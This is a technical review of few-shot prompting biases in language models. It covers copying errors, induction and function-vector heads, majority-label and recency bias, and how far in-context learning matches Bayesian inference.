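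Ali and colleagues define a copying error as a wrong answer that matches any label in the prompt. They located neurons linked to these errors using a vowel-counting task, then removed the same neurons on other tasks. In three small models, most errors on three simple word tasks were copies, and removing the neurons made these errors less frequent. Removing random neurons usually helped little or not at all. But the definition treats copying the most common label and copying the last label as the same error, so the experiment can't show which of the two biases fell. The method also worked on Mamba, a network without attention heads, which suggests that copying isn't limited to transformers.

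### Why removing a few heads may not be enough

If removing a component has little effect, the component may matter little, or others may do the same job. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the second case in a small transformer. Removing any single induction head except the strongest made almost no difference, and without the strongest, the others together still reached about 98% accuracy. Switching off all the heads in the layer except one was more informative, because it showed how much each head could contribute by itself.

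Copying in larger networks also depends on more than a few heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much better a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. Five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of the improvement, and the wider group of heads around them accounted for virtually all of it. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that induction heads throughout the layers contribute to a model's tendency to repeat a sequence in its original order. Experiments that remove only five or 12 heads could therefore underestimate how much copying contributes to a bias.

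In an experiment with identical labels, Liu took the output of three attention layers in Pythia-1B, a small open model, after a balanced prompt and inserted it into the run in which every example was labelled "cat". The average probability of "dog" for descriptions of dogs rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had after the balanced prompt. Replacing the output of only four heads restored 87.6% of the difference. But setting the most influential heads to zero didn't reduce the bias, and it made the model perform worse after balanced prompts.

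So these heads can carry enough information to undo the bias, but the bias doesn't depend on them alone. The experiment also did more to balance the model's answers than to make them accurate. With balanced examples, Pythia-1B recognised only 56% of the dogs, little better than guessing between two labels. The inserted output came from a prompt that contained the word "dog", so it may have helped mainly by making the model more likely to answer "dog".

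### What copying leaves unexplained

Induction heads matter a great deal on some artificial tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all of them from models that had to predict made-up token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

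On ordinary few-shot tasks, function-vector heads may matter more than induction heads. Function-vector heads carry a compact description of the task, such as "give the opposite", to the end of the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that few-shot accuracy in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads.

This is evidence against the view that in-context learning is mostly copying, but it is weaker evidence against the view that copying causes the biases. Induction heads could add little to accuracy and still shift the answers towards a common or recent label. To test this, researchers would need to remove each type of head and measure how far the answers shift between labels.

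Examples can also interfere with one another when there are no labels to copy. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the values of linear and quadratic functions. They then showed these models up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and asked for another value of the quadratic function. More linear examples generally increased the error, while adding quadratic examples reduced it by less each time.

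The answers here are numbers on a continuous scale, so there can be no majority label. The early examples also kept their influence after many later ones, which a strong recency bias would have prevented. Each training sequence contained only one function, so the models were never trained to discard old examples. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on the quadratic ones, which suggests that such interference depends partly on training, not just on the network's design.

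The effect of always-A prompts is harder to explain by copying. An induction head can copy "A" after "Answer:", but GPT-OSS-20B also used the pattern when it had to write out the option's text, so there was no repeated letter to copy. The model must have represented the position of the correct option, not just the letter after "Answer:".

If copying affected only the final letter, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering would argue for the correct option and then write "A" anyway. Some answers do reverse in this way, but others argue coherently for the wrong option. If the pattern in the prompt caused one of those wrong arguments, it must have affected the model before it wrote the letter.

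If the first option is correct in every example, a model could pick up a bias toward it in several ways. When the examples include worked reasoning, each one argues for the first option, and the model might copy this when it writes its own reasoning. Function-vector heads might also encode "choose the first option" as part of the task. Some models detect the pattern and mention it in their reasoning, in which case the reasoning is part of the cause.

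Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's eventual answer from its hidden states just before the reasoning begins. They would train the probe on ordinary prompts and then apply it to always-A prompts. If the probe predicted A for questions the model would otherwise get right, the pattern would have influenced the model before the reasoning began. If the prediction moved to A only later, the shift would have happened during the reasoning.

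The middle-layer results from GPT-J and Llama show that a bias can appear late in the computation of a single token. Those models answered with a label straight away, so the results don't settle how early a bias appears in a long text.

A probe's success wouldn't be proof either because, as Halawi and colleagues point out, a probe can often extract an answer from hidden states even if the model doesn't use that information. A stronger test would replace the hidden states before the reasoning with those from a mixed prompt, and check whether the model's reasoning still supports A. It would also need to block attention to the original examples, because otherwise the model could pick up the pattern again with every word it writes.

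## Is it a mistake to follow the pattern?

Someone who sees five solved questions, each with the answer (A), might reasonably suspect that the next answer is (A) too. If an author places the correct one of four options at random, all five answers will be (A) in only one prompt out of 1,024. Label counts are also evidence, since three positive film reviews out of four may mean that positive reviews are common in the collection they came from. Part of what researchers measure as bias could therefore be sound inference from the prompt. Whether it is depends on how far the pattern shifts the model's prediction and how much information the model already has about the new question.

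Bayes' rule provides a standard for comparison. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Rescaling the results to add up to one gives the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

### Five correct answers at A

Suppose the reasoner gives a 1% prior to the hypothesis that the author always puts the correct option at A, and 99% to random placement among four positions. After five examples,

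$$P(\text{always at A}\mid\text{five at A}) = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\times(1/4)^5} \approx 0.91.$$

Random placement would also put the next correct option at A a quarter of the time. The examples alone therefore give A a probability of 93.4%, and each other position 2.2%. The reasoner multiplies these figures by what it knows about the question itself and rescales. Here is the result for a reasoner who thinks B is probably right and for one who is almost certain of it:

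| Option | From the examples | Knowledge, unsure | Combined | Knowledge, almost certain | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.4% | 10% | 82% | 0.03% | 1% |
| B | 2.2% | 70% | 14% | 99.9% | 99% |
| C | 2.2% | 10% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| D | 2.2% | 10% | 2% | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The unsure reasoner should answer A, and the confident one should stay with B. Both want the correct option and treat an option's position as evidence of whether it is correct.

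With these numbers, the five examples multiply the odds of A against B by about 42, whatever the question. The two answers become equally likely when the reasoner's own knowledge gives B about 93%. Multiplying the odds by 42 adds the same constant to the log-odds for every question, and calibration removes exactly this kind of shift. So a constant shift isn't in itself a sign of bad reasoning, although it can be too large for the evidence.

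The conclusion depends on the prior. If the reasoner starts with a probability of one in 10,000 for "always at A", five examples multiply the odds of A by only 1.4, and even the unsure reasoner should answer B. More examples strengthen the case for A. With the 1% prior and 14 examples, as in one of the tests on Claude, even the reasoner who is 99.9% sure of B should choose A.

That last result assumes a rule without exceptions. If the author instead puts the correct option at A 95% of the time, the examples can multiply the odds of A by at most 57, however many there are. The reasoner who is almost certain of B then still gives it a probability of about 98%. Few real patterns have no exceptions, so following the pattern is defensible when a model assigns no answer a high probability, but a failure when it would otherwise assign the correct answer a probability close to 1.

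### Which experiments separate the two cases?

The test with questions made of random words covers only the case where the model is unsure of the answer. The pattern was the only information in those prompts, so following it was the right choice. When Nowak and colleagues used everyday questions, the pattern always agreed with the correct answer, so following it could never be an error.

The always-A tests on Claude did set the pattern against the correct answer, but the only reported result was the drop in accuracy. Losing a correct answer that was little more than a guess lowers accuracy as much as losing one the model was sure of. A drop of a few points could therefore come entirely from near-guesses. In that case, following the pattern may have been a reasonable use of the evidence that led to errors because the experimenters had removed every question with the answer A.

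To separate the cases, an experimenter has to measure the model's confidence in each answer before showing it the pattern. For their rate matching, Imran and colleagues already ask each question many times with and without a cue. Doing the same with mixed and always-A prompts would show whether the switches occur mainly on questions where the model's answers already vary. If it switches just as often on questions it gets right every time without the pattern, it isn't weighing the pattern against its knowledge. The experimenter would also need to check that the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because an overconfident model could look resistant to the pattern while making more mistakes than it should.

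### Three positive reviews and one negative

For label counts, a simple prior treats every possible share of positive reviews as equally likely. After $k$ positive reviews out of $n$, the probability that the next one is positive is then

$$P(\text{Positive}) = \frac{1+k}{2+n}.$$

With three positives and one negative, this gives Positive a probability of 4/6, or two-thirds. That doubles the odds of Positive, a mild shift. A clear review keeps its label, and the answer changes only if the text alone would give Positive a probability between one-third and one-half.

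Even this shift may be too large, because the formula assumes that the examples are a random sample, and people who write prompts often choose examples to illustrate the labels. A reasoner who expects a rough balance, as strongly as if they had already seen nine reviews of each kind, would move only to 13/24, or 54%.

Under the simple prior, eight examples with the same label give that label a probability of 9/10. Suppose a description would be 95% likely to be "dog" on its own, and all eight examples are labeled "cat". The text gives odds of 19 to 1 for "dog" and the examples give odds of 9 to 1 for "cat", so "dog" is still 68% likely. Liu tested six small models on such prompts, and none got more than 12% of the items from the other class right. Unless the models could hardly tell the classes apart, they favored the label in the examples much more than the counts justify.

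The models' reliance on label frequency in Xu and colleagues' medical-image study is easier to defend. A doctor reading an ambiguous X-ray should consider how common the condition is among the patients, and the examples are the model's only evidence of that. Relying on the proportions in the examples lowered accuracy because the researchers had set them, but the models had no way to detect this.

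### Recency bias needs a different defence

The counts in PPPN and NPPP are the same, so the formula gives Positive two-thirds after both. This follows from an assumption called exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n) = p(z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,z_{\sigma(n)}) \quad\text{for every reordering } \sigma.$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) stresses that treating order as irrelevant is an assumption about where the examples come from, not about the network that reads them. If reviews are drawn independently from one collection, their order carries no information. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that an exact Bayesian predictor then ignores order, because the examples enter its calculation only as a product of probabilities, which is the same in any order.

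So label counts don't justify favouring Negative after PPPN. That preference could still be sound under the assumption that labels come in runs. PPPN contains two repeats and one change, so the same formula, applied to repeats, gives a 60% chance that the next label repeats the last one, Negative.

Researchers could test this defence with the label sequence PNPN. It contains three changes and no repeats, so a reasoner learning about runs should expect another change and give Positive a probability of 80%. A model that simply favours the last label would choose Negative.

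Another possible belief is that the source of the examples can change, which makes old examples less relevant. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested open models on sequences of 100 coin flips. The chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest. The models' predictions were closer to those of a Bayesian reasoner that gradually forgets old flips than to those of one that doesn't. At each flip, the forgetful reasoner multiplies its running counts of heads and tails by a discount factor $\gamma$, where $\gamma = 1$ would mean no forgetting, then adds one to the count for the new result.

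The best-fitting factor ranged from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The researchers call the discount slight, but at 0.31 the last flip counts for more than all the earlier ones together. If the same factors applied to film reviews, and the reasoner started with a count of one for each label, the probability of Positive would be:

| Discount factor | After PPPN | After NPPP |
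|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing forgotten) | 67% | 67% |
| 0.91 | 65% | 70% |
| 0.31 | 30% | 97% |

After PPPN, a model favors the majority label if its factor is above about 0.54 and the last label if it is below. Four of the eight models in the study fall on each side. Gupta, Corona and colleagues write that training on instructions generally made models forget faster, but that was true of only two of the three pairs they compared, and in the Mistral pair the factor rose.

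Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found factors below 1 in all six models they tested, using dice and numbers drawn from a bell curve. The source changed halfway through these experiments too. Forgetting old evidence is the right strategy after such a change, and a model that forgot only when it detected a change would also get a fitted factor below 1. The experiments therefore don't show how much these models forget when the source stays the same, as it does in most few-shot prompts.

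### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The idea that few-shot prompting works by Bayesian inference comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject and style. To predict the next word of a short biography, a model has to work out that it is reading a biography, where a nationality tends to follow a name. Xie and colleagues call this hidden theme a concept. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model can infer the concept the two lines share and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". Its prediction averages over the concepts that might be behind the prompt:

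$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\,p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\,d(\text{concept}).$$

As examples accumulate, the intended concept comes to dominate this average. Xie and colleagues proved this for artificial documents, assuming the model has learned their statistics perfectly. Prompts are odd texts, since a normal biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", but the proof still holds if each example provides more information about the concept than these jumps obscure.

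They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of such documents. The networks learned from examples in the prompt, but not if all the training documents shared one concept or if the prompt used a concept absent from training. Changing the order of four examples still shifted accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Order effects are less direct evidence against the Bayesian account than they may seem. Documents have an order, so a reasoner whose prior comes from documents has no reason to treat lines of text as exchangeable. A network can also be sensitive to order because it has learned the statistics imperfectly. In one comparison, the smallest transformer reached only about 60% accuracy even with 64 examples. But if a Bayesian reasoner can have any prior about order, calling a model Bayesian rules out very little, so later researchers chose a specific assumption about order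 and tested it.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, asked whether models behave like Bayesian reasoners when the data really are exchangeable. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a predictor that treats any number of observations as exchangeable is equivalent to Bayesian inference about some hidden quantity. One consequence is the martingale property:

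$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_{1:n}) \quad\text{for every } k>0.$$

If the model continues the sequence with its own guesses, its prediction should stay the same on average, because the guesses contain no new information. The label-count formula meets this condition. After three positives and one negative, it gives Positive a probability of 2/3. Adding a guess to the counts changes this to 5/7 if the guess is Positive and 4/7 if it is Negative. The average, weighted by how likely each guess is, is still 2/3.

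Falck and colleagues showed models such as Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4 a series of 50 coin flips and let them continue it. Over the next 25 flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner; GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 flips, the models fell outside that range more often. Most of them also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed with short texts about symptoms and diseases. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

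Failures over long continuations are weaker evidence than the others because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, small errors add up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 flips and a 63% chance in 100.

The martingale test can also miss recency bias, because a predictor can pass it and still depend heavily on order. After PPPN, the forgetful reasoner with a factor of 0.31 gives Positive 30%. Adding a label drawn from that prediction moves the probability to 78% if the label is Positive or 9% if it is Negative, but the weighted average is still 30%. Falck and colleagues' third check, which tests whether uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, could catch this reasoner, because a reasoner that keeps forgetting never becomes sure. Two of the models they tested on it, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, became sure more slowly than a Bayesian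 reasoner would.

Later work found that some violations are temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text. The average probabilities of the options drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting the text with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that settling doesn't prove that the model now reasons soundly. A model that had started to copy its own earlier answers might settle too.

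*Position* (2025) reports that even networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction become slightly too certain over the first few steps before their predictions stabilise. A similarly small, early deviation in a language model is therefore weak evidence that its predictions aren't Bayesian.

### How far from Bayesian?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data. They measure the deviation as the extra bits the model needs to encode each new observation, compared with a Bayesian predictor. For sequences of zeros and ones, the excess after 256 symbols was 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for the 14B version. Both are small compared with the one bit needed to encode the result of a fair coin flip.

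But few-shot prompts are usually much shorter than 256 examples. For sequences of four symbols, Chlon and colleagues report the loss only after averaging the model's predictions over different orders, which cancels out much of any recency bias. The loss in bits is also a poor guide to the final answer. Lowering a label's probability from 51% to 49% adds only about a thousandth of a bit to the loss, but it changes which label an experimenter records.

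When eight examples were put in 16 random orders for 1,200 MMLU questions, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer typically varied by 1.6 percentage points between orders. With results averaged over the orders, the model still got 359 questions wrong, including 319 that it got wrong in every order. For this model and benchmark, the order of the examples explains few of the mistakes.

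A model can also read text from left to right without being very sensitive to the order of its examples. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer, trained for Bayesian prediction, whose predictions barely changed when its 20 examples were reordered.

Apart from order effects, models can also update by the wrong amount, and larger models don't always come closer to the ideal. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters up to 100 coin flips, one at a time, and compared their predictions with those of the same label-count formula. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved too close to 0 or 100%.

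Samanta and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but the prompt asked the models to predict the next flip. If a coin lands on heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction is heads every time. A model that has learned to give its best answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on heads without misjudging the coin's bias. Label probabilities in few-shot prompts may likewise reflect the model's best answer rather than its estimate of how often each label occurs.

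Models update on evidence much more accurately when they reason before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented eight classes of protein and told five models how likely each class was and how likely each experimental result was for each class. Without reasoning, all five updated badly. After six experiments, they gave the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability on average than an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the three models that supported it computed the probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

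So reasoning models can do calculations at least as hard as the one for five answers at A. But Filbry and colleagues stated all the probabilities and asked for a posterior. A few-shot prompt does neither, so the model would have to notice the pattern, choose a prior for it and decide that the calculation was worth doing.

Experiments with coin flips and invented proteins are also limited because the model has no knowledge of its own that conflicts with the evidence in the prompt. They test whether a model updates by the right amount when the prompt is its only evidence, so they are most relevant when following a pattern is already easy to defend.

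### The statistics of the examples and the user's purpose

One could object that the user's purpose determines the task, whatever the examples have in common. A teacher who writes five sample questions and carelessly puts every correct option first still wants the right answer to the sixth. On this view, a model that answers (A) because the earlier answers were all (A) has misunderstood what the teacher asked for, even if its statistical inference was sound.

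A model can't observe the user's purpose and has to infer it from the prompt. In Xie and colleagues' example, only the earlier lines show that the user wants Marie Curie's nationality rather than her occupation. A model that ignored what its examples had in common couldn't learn from them.

Both sides have a point, because "the answer is always A" can mean two things. It can mean that the author always puts the correct option at A, as in the calculation above. The goal is then still to find the correct option, and the pattern helps a reasoner who is unsure. It can also mean that the author wants the letter A whatever the question. Hardly anyone wants that, and the effort of writing real questions is evidence against it, so this second hypothesis deserves a far smaller prior than the first. The objection is valid against a model that acts on the second hypothesis.

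Whether a user wants a model to draw a statistically sound inference from the pattern also depends on the user's purpose. Someone testing a model's medical knowledge learns nothing from answers based on where the correct options appeared in the examples, but someone who needs to fill in a form correctly might be glad of the help.

Whether order should matter also depends on the task. Chlon and colleagues distinguish orders that leave the task unchanged from orders that are part of it, as in a chronology. They changed the position information inside Qwen2.5-7B so that it no longer indicated where in the prompt an example stood. On exchangeable symbols, this cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21 and made the predictions only slightly worse. In a control task where the first example was the relevant one, the model's average loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from 0.12 to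 0.66. A model that ignored order would therefore fail when the user intended it to matter. For worked solutions, Chung and colleagues argue that order should matter because the model builds on earlier solutions as it processes later ones.

A user can settle some of these questions by stating the purpose. Saying that the correct options are in random positions should reduce the prior for "always at A" to almost nothing. But models probably give such statements too little weight. When Gupta, Corona and colleagues told models how often a coin landed on heads, the versions without instruction training mostly kept their built-in preference for heads. The instruction-trained versions did better but still leaned towards heads.

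In Chua and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 often copied a wrong label from an example even though the prompt told it to ignore wrong labels. The instruction made the purpose clear, so copying the label was a mistake by either standard whenever the model could identify it as wrong.
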